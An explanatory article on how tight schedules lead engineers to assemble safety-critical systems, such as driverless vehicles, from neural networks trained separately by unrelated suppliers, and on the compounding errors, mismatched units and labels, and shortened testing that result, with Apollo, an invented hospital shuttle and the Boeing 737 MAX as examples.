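# Tight development schedules and critical systems built from several unrelated neural networks

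## What does it mean to build a critical system from unrelated neural networks?

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and missile guidance. Engineers have traditionally written the software for these systems by hand to meet a written specification. More recently they have added neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, mostly for tasks that nobody can reduce to rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

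One safety function often needs several networks, perhaps one to find objects, one to name them and one to estimate where they will move. Designing and training them to work together takes time, data and specialists. Usable networks for each job often exist already, in another department, at a supplier or on a public website, so a team with a deadline has an obvious reason to connect those instead. A component network is a network that serves as part of a larger system, and the integrator is the organisation that joins the parts and puts the result to use. Component networks are unrelated when different teams or suppliers trained them with no plan for them to work together.

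### What makes a system critical

According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Safety means keeping that risk below the level society tolerates in a given setting. The tolerable level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service. It is very low for commercial jets, whose fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of flying every day. Many industries also grade safety functions on a four-step scale of "safety integrity levels". A traffic light might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. Each higher level requires more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on the design.

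A network is therefore never critical by itself. An object detector can fail in a photo app without hurting anyone, but the same detector becomes part of a critical system when an integrator connects it to a vehicle's brakes. The people who trained it may never learn of this use.

### What a network learns, and why people have to measure it

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2025), in *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the usual way to train one. A program feeds a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the answers people attached to those examples, and condenses the difference into one number, the loss. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats these steps until the loss is acceptable. Their example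 is a driverless student race car on a track marked by blue and yellow cones. To process the camera images, they took YOLOv5, a ready-made object detector, and trained it further on pictures of cones. The trained network can draw boxes around cones in images that resemble its training images, although nobody wrote down what a cone looks like.

The specification for an anti-lock brake controller states when to release pressure on a locking wheel, and an inspector can check the code against it. For a neural network, developers specify the data and the loss, and training produces whatever behaviour happens to reduce that loss. They find out what the network does by running it on examples they kept out of training and counting the errors, so the result describes only those examples. The National Academies warn that even a loss of zero on the training data guarantees nothing about new inputs,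 and existing mathematical bounds rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

According to the same report, a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Coverage is hard to determine, partly because many projects train on data collected for another purpose, and partly because no two camera images have the same raw pixels.

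The National Academies treat a 5 percent error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Under existing practice, the most critical software is expected to have a failure rate below one in a billion. The two rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, though they measure different things. Mislabelling one photograph is not equivalent to a brake failure. Even so, the National Academies report calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The rest of the system has to make up the difference, so it matters a great deal how the networks connect to each other and to the ordinary code around them.

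### Trained together, trained apart, unrelated

Developers can train several connected networks as one by running each example through all of them, computing the loss on the final output and adjusting every parameter together. A classifier trained this way adapts to the typical mistakes of the detector that feeds it, because those mistakes are part of its training input.

In driving software this approach is called "end-to-end". *Moving Forward*, a 2024 review of autonomous driving systems by Wang, Maleki and colleagues, contrasts it with the modular approach, in which engineers split driving into perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control, and can train each part independently on data suited to it. The vision parts may learn from general photograph collections such as ImageNet and COCO, and the laser-scanner parts from street recordings such as KITTI. According to the review,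 modular systems are easier to inspect and maintain, but errors can pass from module to module, and a single jointly trained model reduces that accumulation. The two categories are not sharply separated. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a 2026 comparison, places three research systems that the literature calls end-to-end (TransFuser, UniAD and LAV) close to a hybrid category, because their training also scores intermediate perception results.

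Separate training alone doesn't make networks unrelated. Two departments of one company can train a detector and a path predictor separately and still agree on the same list of object types, camera position and test. Networks are unrelated when nobody has made such an agreement, and in practice this is a matter of degree. Coordination can be limited even within a single project. Peldszus and colleagues examined open-source applications and found that developers seemed to train the individual models independently.

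Where do ready-made networks come from? Usually from one of four places, and what the integrator can find out shrinks roughly in this order:

- **In-house teams.** Another group trained the network for its own product. The integrator can at least ask for the data and the test records.
- **Suppliers.** A company sells the network, often inside a larger product, with documentation and a contract. The training data often stays with the supplier.
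- **Public model collections.** Sites such as Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub and NVIDIA NGC offer trained networks for download. The integrator gets the parameters and whatever description the uploader wrote.
- **Paid online services.** The network stays on the provider's computers. The integrator sends an input over the internet and gets an output back, and the provider may replace the network behind the service.

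Public collections of pre-trained models are the best documented of these sources. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) found that 1,209 of 2,928 open-source projects, or 41 percent, load models from such collections. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Davis and Tian, 2025) reports that 52.6 percent of the open-source projects it studied reuse more than one pre-trained model. These figures show that the practice is widespread among programmers and that the models are easy to get, but they don't cover critical systems. There is no comparable count for integrators of vehicles or weapons.

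### Four ways to connect networks

Sens and colleagues also worked out how the models inside one application relate to each other, and their method affects how widely the result applies. They started from public GitHub projects that depend on one of three popular machine-learning libraries, kept those written mainly in Python with at least 100 stars and 5,000 lines of code, and removed copies, which left the 2,928 projects. From a random sample of 160, they picked the 26 finished applications that use machine learning for a real task and read the code of each for up to two hours.

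Of those 26, 23 contained more than one model. "Model" is slightly wider than "neural network" here, since a few of the applications use older statistical methods, but 21 of the 26 use deep neural networks. The authors sorted the 23 into four patterns:

| Pattern | Systems (of 23) | How the models relate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative | 15 | Several models for one task; the user or the program picks one |
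| Independent | 7 | Models for separate tasks, no exchange between them |
| Sequential | 7 | One model's output becomes another's input |
| Joining | 2 | Another model or ordinary code merges several outputs |

The counts add up to more than 23 because eight systems use more than one pattern. At most nine of the 23 systems pass one model's output to another or merge two outputs, which are the arrangements that worry safety engineers most.

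**Alternative** models look like a safety feature, but only the chosen model runs and no other model checks its answer, so they usually don't make the system safer. Redundant networks, which do the same task so that one can catch another's error, are a separate idea with problems of their own. Alternatives create a large number of possible systems. One application in the sample, which detects falls in video, has a block of code with 19 alternatives for which model to load. Each exact combination of component versions, settings and connecting code is a configuration, and a test of one configuration is weak evidence about another. Choosing the model is therefore a safety decision, even when it looks like a one-line edit to a settings file.

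With **independent** models the burden is lighter. VIAME, an image-analysis toolkit in the sample, offers functions such as outlining objects and classifying images that a user can run separately, and an error in one does not affect the others. In a vehicle this independence is easy to overestimate. A lane-keeping function and a sign-reading function may share no data and still act on the same brakes and steering, so someone has to decide which command takes priority.

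In the **sequential** pattern, one network's output becomes another's input. In home-robot, a research tool in the sample, one model processes sensor data and a second uses the detected obstacles to steer the robot. The second model receives only the first model's output, so it lacks anything the first one missed unless other code or another sensor supplies it. The first model's errors may also produce inputs that weren't in the second model's training data. Integrators therefore have to know what kinds of errors the first network makes, as well as how often it makes them.

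**Joining** was the rarest pattern, and the paper calls it the most complex. The student race car is a small example. One network finds cones in the camera image and gives their colour, another finds cone centres in the laser scan, and a fusion step merges the two outputs into positions and colours. If the camera network detects a cone and the laser network doesn't, the car's response depends on a merging rule that a programmer wrote or a further network learned. That rule is itself a safety component, and the accuracy figures for the two detection networks don't cover it.

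Peldszus and colleagues, from the same research group, describe a further arrangement, *forking*, in which one network passes its output to several others. In a program they found on GitHub, a YOLOv5 detector marks objects of interest, then one model reads traffic lights and another classifies road signs. If the detector misses a region of the image, neither of the other models receives it.

These are small samples of public code, much of it prototypes, and Sens and colleagues draw only qualitative observations from the 26 applications. One finding probably does carry over to industry, if only because it concerns a missing method. They observed no systematic strategy for integrating several models in any of the applications. Developers improvised, with conversion steps scattered through the code.

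### Apollo, a real system with many networks

The best-documented driving system of this kind is Apollo, an open-source platform that the Chinese internet company Baidu develops. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, searched the code of version 5.0 for model files, removed duplicates and outdated ones, and traced where the rest sent their outputs. They reported 28 models. Their inventory groups them by task:

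| Task in Apollo 5.0 | Entries | What they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 4 | One detector; three colour recognisers for horizontal, vertical and square lights |
| Lanes | 4 | Two designs, one of them in three versions |
| Obstacles | 9 | Five for camera images, four for laser scanners |
| Paths of other road users | 14 | Ten for vehicles, four for pedestrians |

The entries sum to 31. Counting the pedestrian predictor's four steps in the inventory as one model gives 28, which presumably explains the paper's figure.

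The number also overstates how many networks run at one time. Four of the camera models are alternatives for obstacle detection, and a developer chooses between them in a configuration file. Apollo has several laser-scanner models because it supports scanners with 16, 64 and 128 beams. Peng and colleagues warn that some models may have had less training data or use a weaker design than others, and that a developer who selects an old one may cause a life-critical error.

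Other parts of Apollo do form chains. To read a traffic light, the software first looks up on a detailed map where a light should be. The detector then draws boxes around lights in the camera image, and one of the three recognisers, chosen by the light's shape, returns a probability for each colour. If no probability exceeds 0.5, ordinary code reports the colour as unknown. A tracking step can then overrule that result based on the colour a moment earlier, using rules such as "yellow does not turn green next". For obstacles, a fusion step merges results from camera, laser and radar, and each object's type and position on the road determine which path predictor receives it. Much of the system's safety therefore depends on hand-written thresholds and rules between the networks, most of which users can change.

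On this evidence, Apollo is only partly built from unrelated networks. Its developers used models from four software frameworks, so the models are maintained unevenly and may perform unevenly. But one company, Baidu, maintains the platform, and the study doesn't show that unconnected teams built the models or that a deadline forced the design. A carmaker that adds its own networks to Apollo is closer to building a system from unrelated networks, with Baidu as one of several suppliers.

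The count of 28 also applies to only one version of Apollo in one year. Peldszus and colleagues repeat it in their 2025 publication without a version number, although Apollo had changed a great deal by then. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts Apollo at version 7.0 in December 2021. ApolloAuto's *Releases*, the project's official release notes, describe version 9.0's perception software as something developers extend through packages and plug-ins. Wang and colleagues list some of that version's networks, including a YOLO-based model for camera images and CenterPoint for laser data, but give no total. In December 2024 Baidu launched version 10.0 around what it calls an Autonomous Driving Foundation Model, as Gabriella (2024) reported for the trade outlet Gasgoo in *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*.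 A foundation model is one large pre-trained network that developers adapt to many tasks, so the number of separate networks may well have fallen since 2020.

### An invented example: the hospital shuttle

Apollo is too large to reason about in detail, so a smaller, invented system is useful. A company wants to run a driverless shuttle at low speed between a hospital's buildings, and the shuttle needs to avoid obstacles. The company is the integrator and trains no networks itself. It licenses a detector from supplier A, a classifier from supplier B and a path predictor from supplier C, and its own programmers write the code that connects them.

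Several times a second, data moves through the system like this:

1. The front camera delivers an image. Supplier A's detector returns a set of boxes, each marking a possible object, with a score for how likely it is that something is there. The connecting code discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold.
2. The code cuts out the piece of image inside each remaining box, scales it to the size that the classifier expects and passes it on. Supplier B's classifier returns a label (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or other) and a score of its own.
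3. The code matches each object with the same object in earlier images and so builds up a short history of positions. Supplier C's path predictor takes that history and the label, and returns the positions where the object will probably be over the next few seconds.
4. Conventional planning software, with no network in it, compares those positions with the shuttle's route and decides whether to continue, slow down or stop. A controller then works the brakes and the steering.

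This follows the order that Tang and colleagues give for a typical driving system: sensing, perception, planning, control. It is also realistic for step 3 to depend on the label from step 2, since Apollo 5.0 chose its path predictors partly by object type.

The suppliers designed their networks for other customers. Supplier A trained its detector on dashboard-camera footage from motorways. Supplier B built its classifier to sort photo archives and trained it on sharp pictures of single, centred objects. Supplier C trained its predictor on recordings from city junctions in which people had corrected every position and label by hand. Each supplier can show good test results on data similar to its own training data, but none has run its network connected to the other two.

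The shuttle has a single camera and one network for each task. It has no second detector and no fallback (a simpler, separately checked function that takes over when a network's output cannot be trusted). If the detector returns no box for a person on the path, steps 2 and 3 have nothing to process and the planner's input shows an empty road.

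## How does a tight schedule lead developers to combine networks built elsewhere?

The company behind the hospital shuttle could have trained its three networks itself. Suppose the hospital wants the service to open in 26 weeks, and the engineers draw up two plans. The shuttle and the figures are invented.

| Work, in weeks | Own networks | Licensed networks, as planned | Licensed networks, as it went |
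| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and labelling data | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing suppliers, signing contracts | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Receiving and adapting the networks | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Writing the connecting code | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Testing the whole shuttle | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 26 |

If the company built its own networks, it would finish 16 weeks late. It is under schedule pressure, meaning that the deadline leaves less time than the planned building and testing need. Licensing networks instead removes 24 weeks of data work and training and adds 8 weeks of contracts and adaptation, so this plan meets the deadline exactly with the full 12 weeks of testing. Then one supplier delivers three weeks late, and the connecting code takes three weeks longer than planned. Because the opening date doesn't move, testing is cut to six weeks, even though nobody decided to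 skimp on safety.

Tight deadlines often come from outside the engineering team. They can come from a customer's contract, a competitor's launch, a management target such as Uber's timetable for a driverless taxi service, or an order such as the Pentagon's 30-day limit for adopting new AI models.

### Where the weeks go

Data is the largest item in the first plan and the hardest to schedule. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from three vehicle manufacturers, a supplier and an annotation company, all in the Swedish car industry. The interviewees described finding the right data as a loop in which engineers train a network, look at where it is uncertain, collect more examples of that kind and train again. People label the examples, mostly by hand, and the interviewees complained of inconsistent labels and missing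 guidelines. A manager can set a date for a supplier's delivery more easily than for the end of that loop.

Skipping the data work has a drawback that the table doesn't show. A team that films the hospital's paths for 16 weeks learns that the place is full of wheelchairs, drip stands and people walking slowly in gowns, and it can hold back some of its labelled pictures for testing. The company that licenses its networks has neither that knowledge nor the test pictures unless it sets aside time to collect test data for its own site, and a plan meant to save time is unlikely to include that.

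Several suppliers can work in parallel, which also looks like progress. But nobody can run the joined system until the last part arrives, so the slowest supplier determines when integration can start. If each of three suppliers has an 80 percent chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The project then has about an even chance of starting integration late, although each supplier will probably deliver on time.

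When earlier work runs late, the system-level test loses time because it comes last. This test checks the whole configuration under conditions like those of real use. For *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing*, Martinez Montes, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 software testers in Sweden, from industries that included aviation, cars and healthcare, and found that the time for testing shrinks with every earlier delay. One tester complained of colleagues "changing all the files just before release". When requirements changed under a deadline, testers tended to run the "must-pass" tests and put off exploratory tests and edge cases (rare or extreme inputs). That is a bad choice for a system of neural networks, because learned models are least trustworthy on rare inputs. The study was about how testers handle emotions, so it contains no defect counts and can't show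 how often testers postpone these tests.

Martinez Montes and colleagues conjecture that testers have less authority in teams that ship in short cycles. Older development processes had a separate test phase, and testers could hold back a release. In teams with short cycles, everyone shares responsibility for quality, and a tester who wants a delay has to persuade people. This is a premise of their study, and they did not test it.

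### What studies of time pressure measured

The step from less time to lower quality is the most studied, though nearly all the research is on ordinary software. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 sources selected from 5,414. Among the studies that measured results rather than opinions, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite. Chance could easily explain the differences in two of those three, but at least one of the nine is also statistically weak. Most studies also found that people got more done per hour. The reviewers suspect that quality drops simply because people spend less time on the work.

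Experiments are the best evidence of cause, because the researchers impose the time limit themselves. In one that the review describes, testers under time pressure found fewer defects each but more defects per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers together could find roughly the same number of defects with 59 percent less effort. This approach suits a program that many people can test at once on their own computers. It helps the shuttle company less, because the company probably has one or two shuttles and has to wait for conditions such as a wet November evening.

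In a different experiment, 54 participants wrote test cases and reviewed requirements more efficiently under time pressure, with no significant loss in what they achieved. Moderate pressure may therefore do little harm on a well-defined task. But integrating three unfamiliar networks is not a well-defined task, and the review cites a survey and a case study from industry in which pressure seemed to do more harm. In the survey, an overly aggressive delivery date led teams to omit quality assurance in six of eight failed projects. In the case study, staff at a telecom company chose time pressure as the root cause of 40 percent of defects. Both findings rely on people explaining failures afterwards, when it is easy to blame a deadline.

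Cataldo and Herbsleb, also covered in the review, report the result closest to the shuttle's problem. They analysed which features failed during integration in a project with 1.5 million lines of code and 1,195 features. Time was the most significant factor. Each additional week was associated with a 0.8 percent lower likelihood of failure, or about 5 percent over six weeks. The effect is modest, and it comes from records of past work, where features with more time may have differed in other ways too. No one knows whether the effect would be larger for neural networks built by unrelated teams, but it seems likely, since these developers at least worked on the same product.

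There is a serious argument that very aggressive deadlines can reduce shortcuts. In a theoretical model that several later studies build on, Robert Austin proposed that developers take shortcuts when they fear being the one who misses a deadline. If deadlines are so aggressive that missing them is normal, developers lose that fear and the reason for shortcuts. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) summarises two experiments by Basten and colleagues that support this, in which a higher probability of unrealistic deadlines led to better software. The model depends on people being able to miss a deadline without disgrace, which is nearly the opposite of the situation with a contract date for a public service or a product launch that the chief executive has announced.

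In their own study, Edbert and colleagues ran an automatic code checker on daily snapshots of eight open-source projects with regular releases, among them Django, Kubernetes and Jenkins. The checker measures technical debt as the estimated minutes of work needed to fix all the poor code. Across 371 releases, debt rose before more than half of the deadlines in some projects and stayed level in others. The study has no comparison group without deadlines, and these are routine dates (Jenkins ships every Tuesday), so it shows only that debt can rise as deadlines approach and that disciplined projects can avoid this.

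All of this concerns quality. There is much less evidence that schedule pressure makes developers reuse other people's work. Kuutila and colleagues cite interviews by Blackburn and Scudder in which managers admitted that they had forced developers to reuse more code by giving them too little time. They also cite a survey by Sojer and colleagues, in which developers who felt severe time pressure had a more favourable view of copying code from the internet in ways they knew to be unethical. The managers described the cause directly and from first-hand experience, but they were talking about hand-written code, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent study with neural networks.

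### Why engineers take ready-made networks, and what they check first

When researchers ask engineers why they reuse neural networks, the engineers mostly don't mention deadlines. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who use the Hugging Face collection. Three said they lacked the computing power to train their own models. Five said the models are easy to use and test, and one called them "plug and play". *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) attributes reuse to the engineering cost of deep learning.

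Cost and ease are closely related to time. More computing power shortens training, and one participant didn't think it worth spending "much time" on understanding someone's scripts. Still, these engineers would probably reuse models even without a deadline. The interviews therefore show that reuse saves effort, which is a necessary part of the causal account, but not how much a deadline increases reuse.

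What they check, and in which order, matters more for safety. According to Jiang and colleagues, engineers go through roughly these stages:

1. They define the task: what goes in, what comes out, how fast the model must answer, how large it may be and which licence they can accept. Then they decide whether to reuse a model at all.
2. They pick a type of model and look for a trained copy. Most treat popularity as a sign that other people trust it.
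3. They download a few candidates, train them further on their own data, test them and compare.
4. They deploy the winner, often on different hardware.

Stage 3 tests models on the engineer's own data, but only one model at a time on one task. The format of the input and output is the only criterion in the list that concerns the neighbouring parts of a system, and none covers the errors that one network passes on to the next.

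Developers also lose some of the time they save by reusing models. Ten of the 12 participants reported missing details, such as what data a model had learned from, and nine said that models often performed differently from what their authors claimed. Some couldn't reproduce published results even when they followed the same steps on the same data and hardware. Integrators tend to discover this extra work in the middle of a project, after they have already planned around the time saved.

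These engineers mostly worked on language. Of the 12, 11 had handled language models and six had handled vision models. They chose models freely from a public website, while an engineer at a carmaker has less choice.

### Shortened testing at AI laboratories

Suppliers have deadlines too, as well as the developers who integrate their networks. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI, which builds large general-purpose models, had cut the time for safety testing. According to people familiar with the process, staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had taken months with earlier models, and some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 remembered having six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke,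 said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Unlike the newspaper's unnamed sources, METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, said publicly the same month that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. Google drew a related complaint that spring when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document that normally accompanies a model. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally.

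In its reply, OpenAI accepts that testing had become shorter but disputes that it had become worse. Shorter testing can be just as good, since an automated test may do in an afternoon what took a person a week. The reports also concern tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and give little evidence about whether a model would misread a road sign. They are indirectly relevant to critical systems because an integrator who builds on such a model relies on whatever testing the supplier had time for, and then adds a shortened test of its own.

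The wider claim that competition between laboratories causes premature releases has many supporters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the pressures that make every other AI risk worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and the panel gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. But the description of this risk already included the words "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the scores show how much the experts worry about racing and are not evidence that racing has this effect.

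### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official inquiries have examined schedule pressure, late changes and deaths together only in cases involving conventional software. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, which had no neural networks on board, crashed shortly after take-off, and 346 people died. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) treats the crashes as failures of system integration. According to its summary of the incident analyses, Boeing updated and deployed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors.

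The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and it fitted larger engines to an existing airframe instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres, so MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The first version of MCAS acted only when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and acceleration was high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. From then on, a single faulty angle sensor could trigger it repeatedly, as happened on both fatal flights.

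The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about the changes had reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see their combined effect. The shuttle company had the same problem, though its people were less qualified. In both cases everyone had assessed a part, but the assessment of the whole had not kept up with the configuration.

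The fullest account of schedule pressure is the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published by the committee's majority staff in September 2020. The staff concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led to cost cutting, efforts to keep the programme on schedule and production pressure that jeopardised safety. They cited a countdown clock in a conference room and a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf reported perceiving undue pressure.

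This doesn't quite prove that the schedule caused the crashes. Boeing changed MCAS because pilots found a handling problem in the air, which it would have had to fix under any timetable. Pressure is a plausible explanation for why nobody redid the analysis of the whole system afterwards. Indonesia's accident investigators, who had the narrower job of explaining the first crash, listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, missing guidance in the manuals and a badly calibrated replacement part, but not schedule pressure. The committee had internal documents and testimony that showed pressure and omissions in the same programme at the same time. That is stronger evidence than a correlation across many projects, but it doesn't show what Boeing's engineers would have done with another six months.

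### Reasons that have nothing to do with the deadline

Many integrators would buy networks from several suppliers even without a tight schedule. The car industry has relied on layers of suppliers for decades. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of how companies specify labelled data for driving systems, describes "Tier 1" suppliers, which sell carmakers whole systems such as perception sensors, and "Tier 2" suppliers, which sell components, including embedded software, to Tier 1. A carmaker may therefore receive networks from firms it has no contract with. So the presence of unrelated networks in a car is almost no evidence of a tight schedule.

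Developers also choose networks built elsewhere for their quality. A firm that specializes in detecting pedestrians may well do it better than a shuttle company can, and some of the engineers that Jiang and colleagues interviewed chose models from Google or Meta because those companies clean their data carefully. Buying a network can also cost less than training one, since the supplier spreads the cost of training over many customers.

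Developers may also want to avoid depending on one firm. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentinian financial start-up that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's model Claude. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the only way to appeal was an online form. A company that has been through that will want a second supplier. If the second network is only a replacement, though, the company has two configurations to test.

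The best argument for reuse is safety. A detector that many customers have run for years has had many chances to fail in public, and its supplier has had time to correct it, while a new network from a small team has no track record. The fair comparison for the shuttle company is between a licensed network and one that its own engineers would train in a rush, because the well-built network of the 42-week plan could not have been ready by the opening date. The licensed network is probably the better choice. Licensing could also improve testing if managers spent the weeks saved on running the whole shuttle and did not promise an earlier opening.

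The argument holds only if the network is proven, meaning that the same version has a record from similar conditions and the supplier will show the results. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study often couldn't get even basic facts about public models. A paying customer can ask for more, but Heyn and colleagues found that carmakers and suppliers struggle to state what data a network should learn from, and that conventional purchasing rules get in the way when they try to develop such software together.

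A part's record, even an excellent one, covers only the conditions in which the part was used. When Boeing chose the 737 airframe for its new engines, 737s had been carrying passengers for more than forty years.

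## What goes wrong when networks that were not trained together are connected?

The hospital shuttle's three networks form a chain, with each one feeding the next. Suppose the suppliers honestly report that, on their own test data, the detector is right in 99 percent of cases, the classifier in 98 percent and the path predictor in 97 percent (invented figures). If any error spoils the result, and the errors are independent, the chain is right 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 94.1 percent, of the time. It is therefore wrong almost 6 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as its least accurate network.

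The company then tests the path predictor on the input it gets in the shuttle, which is the classifier's labels and positions calculated from the detector's boxes instead of supplier C's hand-corrected data. On this input, the predictor is right in only 90 percent of cases. The chain's accuracy falls to 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 87.3 percent. The error rate has more than doubled, from 5.9 to 12.7 percent, although no supplier has changed anything.

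The assumption of independence matters much less here than whether the accuracies hold for the inputs that the shuttle supplies, which the suppliers' tests can't show. If the three networks in the first calculation failed on the same cases as often as possible, the chain would be right 97 percent of the time, the same as its least accurate network. If they never failed on the same case, it would be right 94 percent of the time, so 94.1 percent is already close to the worst result that those three accuracies allow. Strictly, the company also has to measure the 90 percent on cases where the detector and the classifier were both right, or the calculation will count some failures twice.

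An error in one network does not always spoil the result. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a vehicle, the shuttle may still stop in time. But outputs that are each good enough on their own can also fail together. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an image-captioning system with three parts: an object detector, a language model and a component that ranks the candidate captions. To predict when the system would fail, researchers had to look at each part's input and at how small errors in each part accumulated, which a pass-or-fail accuracy figure would not show.

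The percentages also apply to a single forecast. The shuttle makes several forecasts a second, and a network often repeats a mistake from one image to the next, so 12.7 percent is neither the risk per trip nor the chance of a collision.

### Entanglement

The idea that a learned component's quality depends on its neighbours is usually traced to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers. They called the problem entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their basic case, a single model has many input signals. If the typical values of one signal change, the model may come to use all the others differently, so nobody can improve one input in isolation. The same applies to training settings and the choice of data.

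The paper bases its argument on experience inside one company and does not measure how often entanglement causes harm. It mostly concerns models that engineers keep retraining, while the shuttle's networks stay fixed between updates. The shuttle's problem is simpler, because the path predictor's accuracy is 97 or 90 percent depending on which networks feed it.

Sculley and colleagues also estimate that a mature system may consist of at most 5 percent machine-learning code and at least 95 percent "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. In a system of licensed networks, the integrator writes the glue code, which no supplier has tested. The most ordinary mismatches arise there.

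### Mismatched units, labels and timing

Networks exchange plain numbers. A value of 0.28 could be a distance in metres, a fraction of the image's width or a probability, and the number alone doesn't show which. Sculley and colleagues list this as a warning sign in a system's design. They recommend that a prediction include information about the model that produced it and how other software should use the prediction.

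A mismatch in timing can make a forecast wrong. Suppose supplier C trained the path predictor on positions recorded ten times a second, but the shuttle's code supplies them five times a second. A woman walks towards the shuttle's lane at 1.4 metres per second, so her successive positions are 0.28 metres apart. The predictor treats them as a tenth of a second apart, so it forecasts her path at 2.8 metres per second, a jogging pace. If she is 4.2 metres from the middle of the lane, she will reach it in three seconds, but the forecast has her there after a second and a half and 4.2 metres past it after three. If the shuttle is due there in three seconds, the planner's forecast shows a clear lane when she is in the middle of it.

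Two suppliers can use the same label for different things. Supplier B's classifier might label a person in a wheelchair "other". If supplier C trained its forecasting network on data that used "other" for bins and traffic cones, that network will predict that the wheelchair stays where it is, even though both networks are working as their suppliers intended.

Conventional software often stops with an error message when it receives the wrong kind of data. A neural network accepts any numbers in the right arrangement and returns an answer that looks normal. For example, some image software stores colours in the order red, green, blue, and some in the reverse order. If the connecting code mixes these up, the classifier still returns labels, but they are less accurate, and the programmers may blame the network.

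### Confidence scores that mean different things

The detector scores whether a box contains an object, while the classifier scores what kind of object it is, assuming there is one. If the detector marks a shadow, the classifier still assigns it one of its four labels, possibly with a high score.

Even scores for the same question may not be comparable. According to the National Academies, a score is well calibrated if it matches how often the output is right, so outputs scored 0.99 are correct 99 percent of the time. Many networks aren't calibrated, or are calibrated only for data like their training data. Suppose the classifier gives people in hospital gowns at dusk a score of about 0.5, although nine out of ten objects with that score are people. If the shuttle's programmers wrote a rule that treats an object as a pedestrian only above 0.7, the shuttle would ignore most of these people.

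The National Academies report calls for calibrated uncertainty from every learned component and notes that this uncertainty can take different forms, such as a probability for a label, a spread of possible locations for a detected object, or a set of places where a pedestrian may be going. Code that combines these forms has to make them comparable, which a single threshold won't do.

This is one of the easier problems to fix. According to the report, calibration needs comparatively little data, as long as the data closely resemble what the system will meet in use. The shuttle company could collect and label a few weeks of images from the hospital grounds and correct the scores without the suppliers' help. It would have to repeat the work whenever a supplier changed its network.

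### When one network's errors become another's input

The drop from 97 to 90 percent is an example of distribution shift. The National Academies describe three causes: training data that don't cover the conditions of use, training on simulations, and a change in how often rare cases occur. Connecting separately trained networks adds another form of the first cause. Even if the weather, streets and people match the training data exactly, the downstream network also receives the upstream network's mistakes, which its training data didn't cover.

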